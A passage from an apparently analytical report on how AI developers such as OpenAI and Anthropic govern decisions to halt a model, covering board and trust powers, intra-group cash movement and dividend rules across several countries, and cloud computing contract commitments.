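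OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, its published policy for deciding when a model is safe enough, applies to models the company uses internally and requires it to stop further development of a model that reaches a critical level of capability in certain fields. Not For Private Gain points out that in May 2026 OpenAI published a narrower document, the Frontier Governance Framework, to comply with Californian and European rules. That document mostly covers models used outside the company and leaves out the commitment to stop development. OpenAI can face penalties under California's AI safety law for breaking the narrower document, but the legal penalty for breaking the Preparedness Framework is less clear.

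The Preparedness Framework dates from April 2025, before the restructuring, and does not mention the committee's power to require mitigation measures. An engineer who checked it to see who could order a halt would therefore get an outdated answer. OpenAI said in August 2026 that it would update the framework.

### Budgets and computing contracts

Paragraph 7 requires the PBC to get the nonprofit's written approval for certain decisions, including changing the mission or the governance guidelines, selling material assets and creating new shares that can vote for directors. It does not list budgets, loans or cloud contracts. It mentions subsidiaries only in the item on asset sales, which covers assets that are material to the PBC and its subsidiaries taken as a whole. So the paragraph does not require the PBC to get approval before signing a ten-year computing contract or sending money to a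 foreign subsidiary.

Large commitments can make a later halt much more expensive, because the PBC must still pay for machines that the halt would leave idle. The committee may have had no say in those commitments. Its members must disregard shareholders' losses when they decide, but that doesn't reduce what the PBC owes.

The committee might use its approval right to claim a say over some contracts. A cloud contract would plainly relate to safety if it let the supplier keep selling a model that OpenAI had withdrawn. A contract that only buys a large amount of computing is harder to classify, because nearly everything an AI developer buys helps make its models more capable. Treating all such purchases as safety matters would give the committee a veto over the whole business, but if none counted, it could not object even to commitments that would make a long halt almost unaffordable for the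 PBC. Not For Private Gain noted in September 2026 that OpenAI had not publicly explained how it interprets "safety and security".

The nonprofit has one firm claim on the PBC's resources. Under paragraph 13, the PBC must provide, without charge, the staff, research, models and other support that the nonprofit reasonably needs for its mission. If they disagree about what is reasonable, the nonprofit's board decides. The committee could use this to get engineers to check that a halt had taken effect, including at a subsidiary abroad. But the paragraph does not let the nonprofit cut off a subsidiary's funding or bring its cash back from abroad.

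The nonprofit's wealth is mostly its stake in the PBC, which Not For Private Gain put at close to $200 billion in September 2026. Those shares would be of little use for paying refunds in the week of a halt. The nonprofit also has a warrant for more shares if the PBC's share price rises at least tenfold within 15 years. Not For Private Gain warned that this could bias the committee towards speed. Paragraph 8 should guard against that because it excludes every interest except the mission, although the nonprofit could still justify favouring speed on the grounds that it would spend the extra money on the mission.

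### What the committee has done

The best evidence that the committee uses its powers is sworn testimony from its chair, Zico Kolter, in May 2026 at the trial of Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman. Not For Private Gain quotes him as saying that the committee had twice "sort of formally requested a delay of models". He said that its requests for more information had also delayed models on many other occasions, and that there had been no pushback.

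So the committee can delay a model's release, and OpenAI's managers have complied. Kolter was describing his own committee's work at a trial in which OpenAI was a defendant, but he was under oath and open to cross-examination. His testimony is weaker evidence that managers would obey an order to stop a training run or withdraw a model that customers were paying for. He described no such order, and a delay is easier for managers to accept because they can still expect to release the model later.

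Not For Private Gain accepts that OpenAI has kept its promise about halting releases, but criticizes how it has handled the other promises. The committee's members are part-time, and the paper found no public evidence that the nonprofit employs anyone to help them oversee the PBC. The nonprofit had not appointed a chief executive. The paper also says it is unclear whether anyone had told the committee about the earlier security failures that led to the Hugging Face attack.

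The staffing complaint seems the most serious, because a committee can't stop work it doesn't know about. Under paragraph 10, Kolter may attend the PBC's board meetings and receives the information its directors receive. If engineers or middle managers don't pass a warning up to the board, it won't reach him by this route. This is a greater problem in foreign subsidiaries, whose staff are further from the board.

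The overlap between the two boards weakens independent judgement but probably speeds up compliance with an order. In September 2026, every director of the nonprofit except Kolter also sat on the PBC's board. Two of them, David Vélez and Robin Vince, joined both boards in July and run companies that are significant OpenAI customers. People who have approved a product launch as PBC directors may be reluctant to let the nonprofit stop it. Once they agree to a halt, however, they can meet an hour later as the PBC's board and order the managers to comply.

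OpenAI has described the committee's role in different ways. After the Hugging Face attack, it said the committee would oversee the investigation. But Bret Taylor, who chairs both boards, testified at the Musk trial that the PBC is the part of OpenAI that "does AI research and ensures safety" and called the nonprofit a "grantmaking organization". He was answering a question about whether the nonprofit had safety researchers, so he was not necessarily denying that the committee can give orders. His answer suggests, though, that the committee depends on the PBC's staff to find the dangers. A lawyer at OpenAI OpCo, LLC, a subsidiary, even signed the California memorandum on the nonprofit's behalf.

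OpenAI had promised that by around the end of October 2026 it would have a second director who sat only on the nonprofit's board, and that the PBC would publish its first annual report on progress towards the mission. Neither had happened when Not For Private Gain published its assessment in September. The second director would matter more for a halt, because Kolter would then have at least one colleague at the nonprofit with no duties to the PBC's shareholders, though the two would still be a small minority of the nonprofit's board.

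### Anthropic's trust and founders

Anthropic's shares began trading on 19 November 2026, according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026). Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1* (2026), filed two days earlier, has essentially the same governance terms as the October filing. The Long-Term Benefit Trust's single Class T share lets it elect and remove four of the seven directors. The founders hold 50.1% of ordinary votes, so they decide who fills the other three seats. Even if public investors all voted together, they could not outvote the Trust or the founders.

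The trust cannot order a halt. NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* notes that the trust cannot directly dismiss the chief executive. If the trustees thought a model was too dangerous, they would first have to persuade the four directors they elect to order a halt. If that failed, the trustees could replace those directors. The four could then outvote the other three and instruct the chief executive, who would instruct the engineers and the subsidiaries. Delaware law would normally let the sole shareholder of a class replace the directors elected by that class in writing within a day, but the trustees would need to agree and have willing candidates ready.

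Anthropic's directors would also apply a different test from OpenAI's. As directors of a public benefit corporation (PBC), they must balance shareholders' financial interests, the interests of people the company affects, and its stated purpose of developing AI responsibly for humanity's long-term benefit. They may put safety first, and NDTV Profit reports that Anthropic warned investors it might delay or abandon opportunities to do so. But a director may also argue that a halt would cost too much, whereas OpenAI's PBC directors may raise cost on a safety question only as it bears on the mission.

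The trust has a board majority only if it fills its seats. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026) describes the charter as it stood on 7 October, before the listing. One of the trust's four seats had been empty since Jay Kreps resigned in May, which left three directors elected by the trust and three elected by shareholders. The chief executive, Dario Amodei, had the deciding vote in a tie. If he opposed a halt, the trust's three directors could therefore have passed it only if another director joined them or the trust filled the empty seat.

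*Who controls powerful AI?* (The Standard, 2026) reports that the members of the safety and risk committee of Anthropic's board at the time of the October filing were Vas Narasimhan, chief executive of the drug company Novartis, and Chris Liddell, a former White House official. Both hold seats that the trust fills, according to loops. Neither is an AI researcher, though Narasimhan's job has probably given him more practice than most people at stopping a promising product on early evidence. thezvi thinks the trust still looks like a good governance body and not an AI safety body. That matters more if the directors have to find the danger themselves than if they get honest test results in time.

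### How others can overrule the trust

The founders cannot use their 50.1% of ordinary votes to elect the trust's four directors, but thezvi reads the October filing as allowing the founders and employees together to overrule the trust. The employees' votes come from Class E shares, which carry no economic rights and give votes only on limited matters. By his account, these shares go almost entirely to employees, in proportion to the shares they have pledged to charity. Since the founders run the company and employ the other voters, the trust would be in a weak position if it wanted a halt that most of the staff opposed.

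Before the listing, the charter gave shareholders no way to override the trust without its consent. loops inferred that any such mechanism must be in the trust agreement, which Anthropic had not published. A voting agreement, also unpublished, may restrict whom the trust can appoint. Outsiders can therefore establish the trust's formal powers more easily than its freedom to use them.

Each continuing founder has one vote on how to use the Class F share, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*, so fewer people will decide as founders leave. Once most of the founders have gone and the share has lapsed, the board will split into three groups of directors with three-year terms, The Standard reports. This would slow any attempt to replace the whole board through shareholder votes, which could protect the board whether it had halted a model or refused to.

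### Who can stop a model at Anthropic

The board has the clearest legal right to order a halt, because Delaware law puts it in charge of managing the company. Day to day, executives make that decision. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy sets out how the company tests its models and decides whether to go ahead with them. The 2024 version left that decision to the chief executive and an officer responsible for the policy, who had to inform the board and the trust before proceeding. Anthropic has since rewritten the policy, so the 2024 version indicates how the company has worked but may not reflect who decides today.

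The trust's share gives it no vote on particular models, budgets or cloud contracts, but the four directors it elects can vote on budgets and cloud contracts. Through them, the trust could oppose a computing commitment that would make a later halt too expensive. OpenAI's nonprofit could do the same through the directors it appoints, despite the gap in its approval list. Both bodies can influence spending by choosing the people who approve it, but this works better over several years than when someone wants to stop a model immediately.

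At the listing, Amodei promised to "pace the training and deployment of AI systems" for as long as it took to be confident that they were safe. He also said Anthropic would not bend to business or political pressure, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO*. The promise covers training as well as deployment, which makes it wider than the express power over releases in OpenAI's memorandum, but it gives the trust no new right to enforce it. thezvi understood the filing to mean that Anthropic would not slow frontier development alone. The two positions are compatible if Amodei meant holding back a particular model that had failed its tests, but harder to reconcile if he meant slowing down in general.

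The cover of Anthropic's filing describes power over one company, Anthropic, PBC, and does not mention subsidiaries. An American company that goes public normally has to attach a list of its significant subsidiaries, but the list gives little more than their names and places of registration. The trust can therefore exercise power over Anthropic Ireland only through the parent's board, which would use the parent's rights as a shareholder. OpenAI's memorandum does put controlled affiliates under the committee's oversight, but it does not name them.

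The charter that loops examined contained one provision that could matter abroad. It required Anthropic to notify the trust before certain acts, including the transfer of a sufficiently capable model. A similar rule at Tarn might have given its trustees a chance to object before the weights went to Shanghai or to the telecoms operator. The rule would cover Shanghai only if sending a file to a wholly owned subsidiary counts as a transfer. Notice would not let the trust veto the transfer, so the trust would also have to act through its directors before the file left.

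### Google, Meta and xAI

Google bought the London laboratory DeepMind in 2014. DeepMind's founders then spent years asking for a legal structure that would give them more independence, partly because they thought a single company should not control very powerful AI. The talks ended in 2021 without a new structure, and Google kept control. Google can therefore order the laboratory to halt a model without negotiating with a separate trust or nonprofit, and its executives can overrule laboratory safety staff who want a halt.

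In 2025 Google's safety framework assigned the review of dangerous capabilities to internal councils at Google DeepMind and Google. These councils may know far more about the models than outside trustees would, but their members work for the company they review. The councils are under Google's executives and the board of its parent company, Alphabet. Google's founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, together hold a majority of Alphabet's shareholder votes.

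Mark Zuckerberg has a majority of the votes at Meta. The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’* reports that shareholder activists tried for years to raise children's safety at Meta's annual meetings, and that the company pushed back. In August 2026, Meta agreed to pay up to $18 billion to resolve concerns about the issue. SpaceX now owns xAI, and SpaceX's listing concentrated power with Elon Musk.

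The controlling shareholder of Meta or xAI could probably bring about a halt quickly. He can instruct the executives, replace directors who object and have the parent use its rights over every subsidiary it owns. Safety staff who wanted a halt he opposed would have no nonprofit or trust to turn to, so they would need to persuade him or rely on a regulator, a court or the press.

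## What financial rules and accounts show about moving money within a group

Headquarters might want to stop paying a subsidiary that has ignored its orders, or to bring cash home to pay for refunds and idle machines after a halt. But each subsidiary owns the money in its bank accounts, so the parent needs a lawful basis for every transfer, even if it can replace every director in the group.

### How money goes down and comes back up

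A parent can buy new shares in a subsidiary, lend it money or pay it for services. Share capital is usually the hardest to get back, because company law restricts its return to protect creditors. A loan is easier to recover, since the subsidiary can repay it whether or not it has made a profit. A service fee pays for work, so the parent gets money back only if the subsidiary makes a profit on the fee and pays a dividend.

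Research subsidiaries often get their income from service fees. OpenAI's British company does research and other work for its American parent, which pays the company's costs plus a margin, according to *Brutális összegeket fizet az OpenAI Londonban* (2026), a report on the company's accounts in the Hungarian newspaper Világgazdaság. In 2025 the company's revenue was £293 million and its pre-tax profit was £31.7 million, which implies a margin of about 12% over its costs. It can therefore make a profit while the OpenAI group makes a large loss.

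Keeping such a team together takes less cash than its total staff costs. OpenAI UK had an average of 110 employees and staff costs of £258 million, but £167.8 million of that was pay in shares. Wages and salaries came to £87.4 million, or about £7.3 million a month. If OpenAI stopped paying the subsidiary's fees, a wealthy backer could cover the wages, but the researchers would probably weigh any shares they stood to lose.

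A sales subsidiary mostly sends money to the rest of its group. Google's Irish company collects advertising revenue from much of Europe and had turnover of €95.1 billion in 2025, according to The Irish Times' *Google Ireland revenue rises on higher search use* (2026). Its administrative costs, which include charges from other Google companies, were €72.9 billion. It paid its parent a dividend of €1 billion, down from €4.5 billion the year before, and another €2 billion after the year ended. The accounts suggest that a group can take far more out of a sales subsidiary through charges for services and technology than through dividends.

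Subsidiaries also send money to their parent as interest and royalties, but transfer-pricing rules require companies in one group to charge each other roughly what independent companies would. A parent that doubled its royalty to empty a foreign subsidiary's account would have to justify the new price to the tax authorities and might lose part of the payment to withholding tax.

An inflated charge can break company law too. In *Aveling Barford v Perion* (1989), a company with no profits to distribute sold land cheaply to another company its owner controlled. The English court treated the sale as an unlawful return of capital to the owner.

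### Cash pools and signatories

Many groups use a cash pool so that headquarters doesn't have to arrange each transfer separately. At the end of the day, the bank sweeps the balance of each subsidiary's account into a main account belonging to the parent or a treasury company. The treasury then sends back what each subsidiary needs. Each sweep is usually a loan, so a subsidiary with €40 million in the pool has a claim for €40 million and perhaps nothing in its own account. (In a notional pool, the bank only adds the balances together to calculate interest, and the cash stays where it was.)

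A sweeping pool gives headquarters its fastest financial control over a subsidiary. If the treasurer declines to send money down one morning, the subsidiary might miss that week's payroll. The subsidiary can demand its money back, but only from the company that has just cut it off. Careful directors of a subsidiary therefore watch whether the company running the pool can repay what it owes, and they may have to leave the pool if it can't. A halt that wiped out most of the group's revenue could easily prompt them to leave.

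Exchange controls keep some subsidiaries out of cross-border cash pools. China lets qualifying multinational groups run these pools within quotas, while India's rules generally keep Indian companies from sweeping cash across borders. Headquarters may therefore have the least access to cash in the countries where it also has the most trouble replacing a director.

Outside a cash pool, control of the money depends on who can approve payments. A bank mandate can require two people to approve any payment above a certain amount. If one works at headquarters and the other at the subsidiary, neither side can move large sums alone. If both work at the subsidiary, the parent may have no practical way to block a payment, whatever its rights as a shareholder.

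In China, companies often authorise paper payments with a finance seal and the legal representative's personal seal, and online payments with USB keys. A general manager who holds all of these could keep paying staff after headquarters dismissed her, at least until the bank accepted a new mandate. She might also open an account at another bank and ask local customers to pay into it. Payroll and bank accounts became part of the 2025 fight over the Chinese arm of the chipmaker Nexperia. If a court freezes an account, even authorised signatories can't use it.

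### What British and Irish companies may pay their parents

A British company can pay dividends only from distributable profits, which the Companies Act 2006 defines as its accumulated realised profits minus its accumulated realised losses. Ireland's Companies Act 2014 has much the same test. A company can have plenty of cash and still fail the test, because the cash may come from a loan, share capital or customers who paid in advance.

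Suppose Tarn Ireland has €40 million in the bank before any halt. It owes its parent, Tarn, Inc., €18 million for services. Another €10 million is share capital the parent put in, and the remaining €12 million is undistributed profit. The Irish company could pay the €18 million bill and a €12 million dividend. To return the last €10 million, it would have to reduce its share capital. The usual way to do that without going to court requires the directors to declare that the company can pay its debts for the next twelve months.

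After a halt, customers' claims for €55 million in refunds would eliminate Tarn Ireland's profit. It could then pay no dividend, and its directors could not honestly make the declaration needed for a capital reduction. Tarn Ireland would still owe the parent €18 million, but repaying it ahead of customers would be risky because, if Tarn Ireland fails, an Irish liquidator can challenge payments from the previous two years that gave a connected company an unfair preference. British law also has a two-year period for connected companies.

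A developer that may need its foreign cash for a halt should therefore bring home what it can in normal times, while the subsidiary can still afford it. Withholding tax is a smaller obstacle in these two countries. The UK does not withhold tax on ordinary dividends. Ireland withholds 25%, but normally exempts an American parent that files the right declaration first.

### What China and India add

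China's Company Law requires a company to cover its past losses and then put 10% of its after-tax profit into a statutory reserve before it pays a dividend. The company can stop adding to the reserve once the balance reaches half of the company's registered capital, the amount its shareholders have promised to put in. China generally withholds 10% tax on dividends to a foreign parent.

If Tarn China earns 100 after tax and has no past losses, it puts 10 into the reserve and declares a dividend of 90. The tax on that is 9, so 81 reaches the parent. The 10 in the reserve still belongs to Tarn China, which can use it to cover losses or expand the business but cannot pay it out as an ordinary dividend. If Tarn China had registered capital of 200 and earned the same profit each year, the reserve would be full after ten years.

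A treaty can lower the tax. A Hong Kong company that owns at least 25% of the Chinese company can qualify for a 5% rate, but only if it is the real owner of the income. A Hong Kong company with no business of its own would probably not meet that condition. China's treaty with the United States leaves the rate at 10%, so it does not help Tarn, Inc.

| Parent and state of the reserve | Put into reserve | Dividend | Tax withheld | Reaches the parent |
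|---|---|---|---|---|
| American parent, reserve not full | 10 | 90 | 9 | 81 |
| American parent, reserve full | 0 | 100 | 10 | 90 |
| Qualifying Hong Kong parent, reserve not full | 10 | 90 | 4.5 | 85.5 |
| Qualifying Hong Kong parent, reserve full | 0 | 100 | 5 | 95 |

For a young AI company, past losses matter more than any of these rates. If Tarn China had lost 300 in its early years, it would have to earn 100 a year for three years before it could start paying dividends. Even a profitable subsidiary cannot send a dividend above $50,000 the same day, because the bank will usually ask for the resolution approving it, audited accounts and tax papers. China also gives a tax credit to many foreign investors who reinvest their dividends there between 2025 and 2028.

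The parent could reduce Tarn China's registered capital and take back the surplus, but creditors can first demand payment or security. Tarn China has to notify them within ten days of the decision. They have 30 days from receiving the notice to make a demand, or 45 days from the public announcement if they received no notice.

A Chinese company that borrows from its foreign parent must also register the loan with the foreign-exchange authorities. Under the usual formula, its foreign debt cannot exceed twice its net assets multiplied by a figure that the central bank adjusts. A subsidiary whose losses have used up its net assets cannot borrow from abroad under that formula, although a foreign-owned company may be able to use an older one. These rules could delay a halt if headquarters has to lend Tarn China the money for severance pay.

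An Indian company can send dividends abroad once it has paid the tax and met the company-law test for profits. The tax is 20% before surcharges, but India's treaty with the United States caps it at 15% for a US parent with at least 10% of the votes. Returning share capital is slower because a capital reduction generally needs a tribunal's approval.

A parent that wants to put new capital into an Indian subsidiary has to pay at least fair value for the shares. The subsidiary must normally issue them within 60 days of receiving the money and report the issue within another 30. It also needs a registration number from the Reserve Bank of India before it can draw on a foreign loan. These rules wouldn't stop a parent that plans ahead, but they make both routes poorly suited to emergencies.

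### DeepMind's accounts

DeepMind's British company shows how little cash a research subsidiary can hold. According to DeepMind's *Directors' Report and Financial Statements* for 2024, its turnover was £1,325 million, all from other Alphabet companies. Its balance sheet has no line for cash, and its current assets of £686 million are entirely debtors, meaning money others owe it. Other Alphabet companies employ its whole workforce.

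The debts owed to DeepMind and due within a year would cover about seven months of its administrative expenses, so it could survive a short cut-off if they were paid. But DeepMind's revenue comes from the group, so Alphabet companies probably owe most of this money. If Alphabet wanted to cut DeepMind off, it could refuse to pay old bills as well as new ones. It would have little need to withhold money, though, since the group can give the staff orders through the companies that employ them.

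DeepMind once relied on loans, and Alphabet waived about £1.1 billion of DeepMind's debt in 2019. The following year, DeepMind's turnover rose from £265.5 million to £826.2 million and it made its first profit, £43.8 million, according to ITPro's *Alphabet helps DeepMind to turn its first ever profit*. DeepMind gave no specific reason for the increase. When a company's customers belong to its own group, a profit may show only that the group has agreed to pay higher prices.

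The 2024 accounts still include a capital contribution of £1,114.8 million, which is probably the waived debt. By waiving it, Alphabet gave up the simplest way to get the money back, which was to demand repayment. DeepMind still paid a £175 million dividend in 2023, although its profit and loss account began that year £670.6 million in deficit. The contribution most likely counted as a realised profit, which more than covered the deficit.

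DeepMind's directors relied on a written assurance from Google LLC, a parent company higher in the group, when they approved the accounts in July 2025. Google LLC promised DeepMind enough financial support to pay all its creditors on time for at least twelve months. Such letters are common, and their legal force depends on the wording, but a parent that cut off the money during those twelve months would be going back on its assurance to the directors.

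The value of a letter of support also depends on the parent's finances. Genuity Science, a Dublin company that sells access to genetic data, had net liabilities of $18.49 million at the end of 2025 and relied partly on short-term loans from its American parent, according to The Irish Times' *Company selling DNA data boosts profits to nearly €5m* (2026). The parent had promised twelve months of funding, but the directors still warned of a material uncertainty because the parent might not be able to raise the money. If an AI developer halted its main product, the directors of several subsidiaries could have the same doubt about their parent's funding at once.

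DeepMind does not disclose how the money to pay its bills moves within its corporate group. It uses exemptions for companies in larger groups to leave a cash-flow statement and details of its transactions with other group companies out of its accounts. Outsiders therefore can't tell how quickly Google could stop the payments.

### Anthropic, MiniMax and Zhipu

Anthropic had $112.4 billion in cash and $19.3 billion in short-term investments on 30 June 2026, as thezvi notes from its filing. These are group totals, so they do not show how much is held in San Francisco, Dublin or Tokyo. IANS's *AI firm Anthropic files for Nasdaq IPO, reports $16.3 billion half-year revenue* (2026) reports that the filing mentions subsidiaries and operations in the UK, the EU, Canada and Asia-Pacific but discloses nothing specific about operations in India.

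Most of the group's cash probably went first to the parent. Anthropic had raised $141.1 billion from investors by the end of June, far more than it had earned from customers. Its November listing and the private share sales alongside it then raised more than $107 billion, according to WGCU's *Investors scramble for a piece of AI giant Anthropic in blockbuster IPO* (2026). Founders selling their own shares received about $2 billion of that, and the parent, Anthropic, PBC, sold the rest of the shares.

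So Anthropic probably would not need to take all the cash out of its Irish subsidiary to pay refunds in the first weeks of a halt. A long halt would be harder to afford, since the company had contractual obligations of $895.4 billion, according to The National Law Review's *Anthropic’s S-1* (2026).

MiniMax, a Chinese developer that listed in Hong Kong in January 2026, has a Cayman Islands parent company and operates mainly in mainland China. Groups with this structure routinely warn investors that the mainland subsidiaries may not make enough profit to pay the dividends the parent depends on, and that registration rules may delay the loans or capital the parent sends them. MiniMax was making large losses when it listed, so its parent could expect to send money into China for some time before receiving any back.

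Zhipu's listed company is registered in Beijing, so once it has brought the money it raised in Hong Kong into China, it can fund its mainland subsidiaries without sending each payment across the border. Exchange controls would matter more if it wanted to fund a foreign laboratory or pay dividends to foreign shareholders. Its headquarters can therefore get at a Shanghai subsidiary's cash more easily than Tarn, Inc. can, and Chinese authorities can reach Zhipu's headquarters more easily than Tarn's.

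### How long Tarn's subsidiaries could last

Suppose Tarn Ireland spends €5 million a month on staff, rent and suppliers. It passes customers' payments on to its parent, Tarn, Inc., which pays it a monthly fee of €5.4 million, equal to its costs plus 8%. The Irish directors then refuse an order from the parent, and the parent stops the fee. With €40 million in available cash and a shortfall of €5 million a month, Tarn Ireland can last eight months.

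| What happens after the fee stops | Available cash | Monthly shortfall | How long the money lasts |
|---|---|---|---|
| No other income, no refunds due | €40m | €5m | 8 months |
| Local consulting work brings in €2m a month | €40m | €3m | About 13 months |
| A bank lends it €20m | €60m | €5m | 12 months, before interest |
| A government pays it €5m a month | €40m | None | As long as the government pays |
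| Customers are due €55m in refunds | €40m | €5m | It is €15m short at once |

The Irish company could last much longer by keeping the payments it collects from customers. If those come to €20 million a month, it has four times what it needs. But customers will pay only while the service works. Once Tarn's engineers switch it off, refunds threaten the company more than the loss of its fee does.

An ordinary bank would probably hesitate to lend to a company whose parent had just cut off its funding. A state-owned bank might lend anyway if the government wanted to keep the laboratory, and €60 million a year is not much for a government trying to build an AI industry. The threat to cut off funding is therefore weakest in the countries that most want a developer of their own.

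Stopping the monthly transfer to Tarn China might not soon shut down the copy of the current model on the Shanghai machines, which is the committee's main worry. Headquarters might expect more because Tarn China has no customers to refund, but the subsidiary could make its cash last by cutting other spending. Suppose it has the equivalent of €6 million and spends €3 million a month, mostly on research. It would run out in two months if it changed nothing. But if electricity and a few engineers cost €300,000 a month, the general manager could drop everything else and keep the model running for 20 months.

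Cutting off money works better against a large new training run. If Tarn China wanted to train its own successor and needed €30 million of rented computing, its €6 million in savings would not cover the bill. The parent could probably prevent the run by refusing to fund it, provided no one else paid for it.

The threat may also work before the money runs out. A manager with two months of cash knows her staff will soon start looking for other jobs, and she may prefer to negotiate. Even then, the committee would probably wait weeks for a result.

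### What a cut-off sets off

Once the fee stops, the subsidiary's directors have to consider whether the company can pay its debts. German managers must file for insolvency within three weeks of the company becoming unable to pay. Irish directors can become personally liable for reckless trading if they run up debts they know the company can't repay, and British directors face a similar rule on wrongful trading. The sensible course for directors may be to stop work early, as headquarters wanted, or to look for another investor, probably against its wishes.

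Employees will also have claims, which fall on the subsidiary first and so shorten the time its money lasts. Staff in Ireland can take a claim for unpaid wages to the Workplace Relations Commission, and in a liquidation some of their wages rank ahead of ordinary debts. An employee in China whose employer fails to pay on time can resign immediately and claim severance of about a month's pay for each year worked. If the employer then ignores an official deadline to pay, it can owe another 50% to 100% of the unpaid wages.

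A subsidiary's creditors can sometimes claim money from the parent. If Tarn, Inc. has promised Tarn China more capital than it has paid in, and Tarn China can't pay debts that are due, Chinese law lets Tarn China or its creditors demand the rest before the agreed date. Tarn, Inc. could therefore stop a monthly transfer of €3 million and then face a demand for €10 million of unpaid capital.

A parent can also lose control of a subsidiary that becomes insolvent. In Ireland, a court can protect a struggling company from its creditors for up to 100 days while an examiner tries to arrange a rescue, which may bring in a new owner. In a Chinese bankruptcy, the administrator takes charge of the company's property, including the machines that hold the model weights. The administrator has to raise money for creditors, and a working AI model might be the most valuable thing the company holds. Tarn,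 Inc. would have to show that it owned the weights and ask for them back, and someone might copy them in the meantime.

A parent that wants the Shanghai machines turned off might therefore do better to keep funding the subsidiary. It could offer to cover wages and rent during a halt if the general manager shuts down the cluster and lets an outside engineer check it. Tarn already sends €3 million every month, so the payment would be routine for the bank. A few more months of payments would cost far less than a fight over a bankrupt company that has a copy of the model.

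## What cloud contracts let a developer stop and what it must still pay

A parent company can replace the directors of a subsidiary that ignores its orders, but it has no such power over Amazon or Microsoft. A developer can demand from a cloud partner only what their contracts allow, and most of these contracts are confidential. Outsiders know the terms mainly from securities filings, company announcements and press reports.

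A developer may have three kinds of contract with the same partner. It can rent the partner's computers to train and run its models. It can let the partner sell access to a model through the partner's own cloud service. Or it can license a model to the partner for the partner's own uses, such as building it into office software. News reports tend to call all three a "partnership", but a halt works differently under each.

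| Contract | What the developer can stop alone | What needs the partner | What the partner can stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Renting computers | Its own training runs and services | Ending the payments early; handing capacity back | Access to the machines, if the contract allows it or the developer breaks the terms |
| Selling through the partner's service | Delivery of new models, and perhaps the current service if it has technical access | Taking the model off sale; telling customers; paying refunds | Sales of the model |
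| Licensing a model | Delivery of later models, if the licence allows it | Ending the use of copies the partner already has | Its own use |

Tarn has the first two contracts with its American cloud partner and the third with the telecoms operator. Cloud companies usually retire models on a published schedule with months of warning, so Tarn would need a clause that allows faster withdrawal on safety grounds. Without one, Tarn could still withdraw the model, but the cloud partner could claim damages.

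### What Anthropic has promised to pay

Anthropic's filing for its stock-market listing is the best public evidence about cloud rental contracts. According to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic grows more reliant on Google, Amazon, Microsoft*, the 26 October version shows that Anthropic must pay at least $114.5 billion to Google by 2033, $110 billion to Amazon by 2036 and $44.9 billion to Microsoft, even if it leaves the machines idle.

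Other press accounts give different figures because they describe different versions of the filing. CNA's *Anthropic's $518 billion AI buildout hinges largely on deals* covers a confidential draft that Reuters saw in September. *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds* (Sean, 2026) gives a higher minimum for Google, taken from an amended version.

| Minimum spending | September draft | Filing of 26 October | Amended filing, by 2 November |
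|---|---|---|---|
| Google | $111.1bn | $114.5bn | $121.3bn |
| Amazon | $110.0bn | $110.0bn | $110.0bn |
| Microsoft | $31.4bn | $44.9bn | $44.9bn |
| Total | $252.5bn | $269.4bn | $276.2bn |

These minimums apply to total spending over many years, not to each month. If Anthropic had bought only $80 billion of services from Amazon by April 2036, it would still have to pay the other $30 billion. Mint's *Explained* says Anthropic can cancel only if Amazon commits a material breach, meaning a serious failure to do what it promised. The September draft had a similar term for Microsoft. A safety halt at Anthropic is not a breach by Amazon, so it would not release Anthropic from the contract.

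However, a short halt might not add to what Anthropic owes Amazon. If Anthropic used little capacity for three months in 2027 and more than planned in 2029, it could still reach $110 billion by the deadline. Yearly minimums in the contract would make this harder. Sean points out that the cloud companies are paid only as they deliver capacity, so a halt next year would leave far fewer machines idle than the same halt in 2030.

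Anthropic has less flexibility with the equipment it leases. It has $161.2 billion of leases connected with the chip company Broadcom, and neither party can cancel them unless the other defaults. It also plans to spend $125 billion to $150 billion on Google's TPU chips for delivery from 2028 to 2031, and up to $86 billion with two smaller cloud companies, Nscale and Lambda, according to a Wall Street Journal report quoted by thezvi.

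The amendment of 10 November put the total at about $900.9 billion, according to IBTimes UK's *'Misanthropic and Evil'*. Not all of that is fixed. IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Reveals AI Computing Commitments Through 2045* warns that a total of $807 billion published by MarketWatch combined firm commitments with spending that might not happen. In the September draft, about 80% of the $518 billion then planned, or roughly $414 billion, was either non-cancellable or payable regardless of use.

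A contract that Anthropic cannot leave also tends to protect the company. If Broadcom could cancel a lease at will, Anthropic might lose the machines that serve its customers. Developers accept rigid terms partly because they fear having too little computing power more than having too much.

### Whether Anthropic can leave SpaceXAI

Anthropic's contracts with SpaceXAI are the main exception, and their terms have changed several times. SpaceX's stock-market filing in May, quoted by Willison (2026), said that Anthropic would pay $1.25 billion a month through May 2029 and that either party could terminate on 90 days' notice. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic to Pay SpaceX Nearly $45 Billion for Computing Deal* (2026) also reported this right to terminate. Stocktwits' *Elon Musk Says Anthropic-SpaceX Deal Is Short-Term* reported that SpaceX amended its filing in June to say that the right began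 only after the first three months.

The companies then greatly enlarged the deal. Anthropic now expects to pay about $3.1 billion a month once SpaceXAI has delivered all the capacity, which should happen in December 2026. It could pay at most $120.5 billion over the full term.

These changes kept the right to cancel on 90 days' notice, but Anthropic can't use it yet. Infobae's *Anthropic pagará hasta USD 120.500 millones a SpaceX por cómputo* (2026) reports that the contracts have initial non-cancellable periods ending in January and March 2027, and that the amendment of 10 November kept these terms. If Anthropic gave notice on the day each period ended, the contracts would end around the end of April and the end of June.

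If Anthropic stopped using all these machines on 1 January 2027 and left both contracts as soon as it could, it would still owe between $12.4 billion and $18.6 billion. The lower figure is four months of the full fee, which it would owe if nearly all the money fell under the contract that ends first. The higher figure is six months of the fee, which it would owe if nearly all the money fell under the other contract. The exact amount is uncertain because the public accounts give only the combined fee, not the split between the contracts.

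SpaceX can also give notice. Elon Musk said SpaceX had asked for a short commitment because it might need the computing capacity back. PitchBook (2026) estimated in June that an emergency move to other suppliers would cost Anthropic $3 billion to $5 billion, and the monthly fee has more than doubled since then. SpaceX, a rival developer, can therefore force Anthropic to reduce its training or its service for reasons unrelated to safety.

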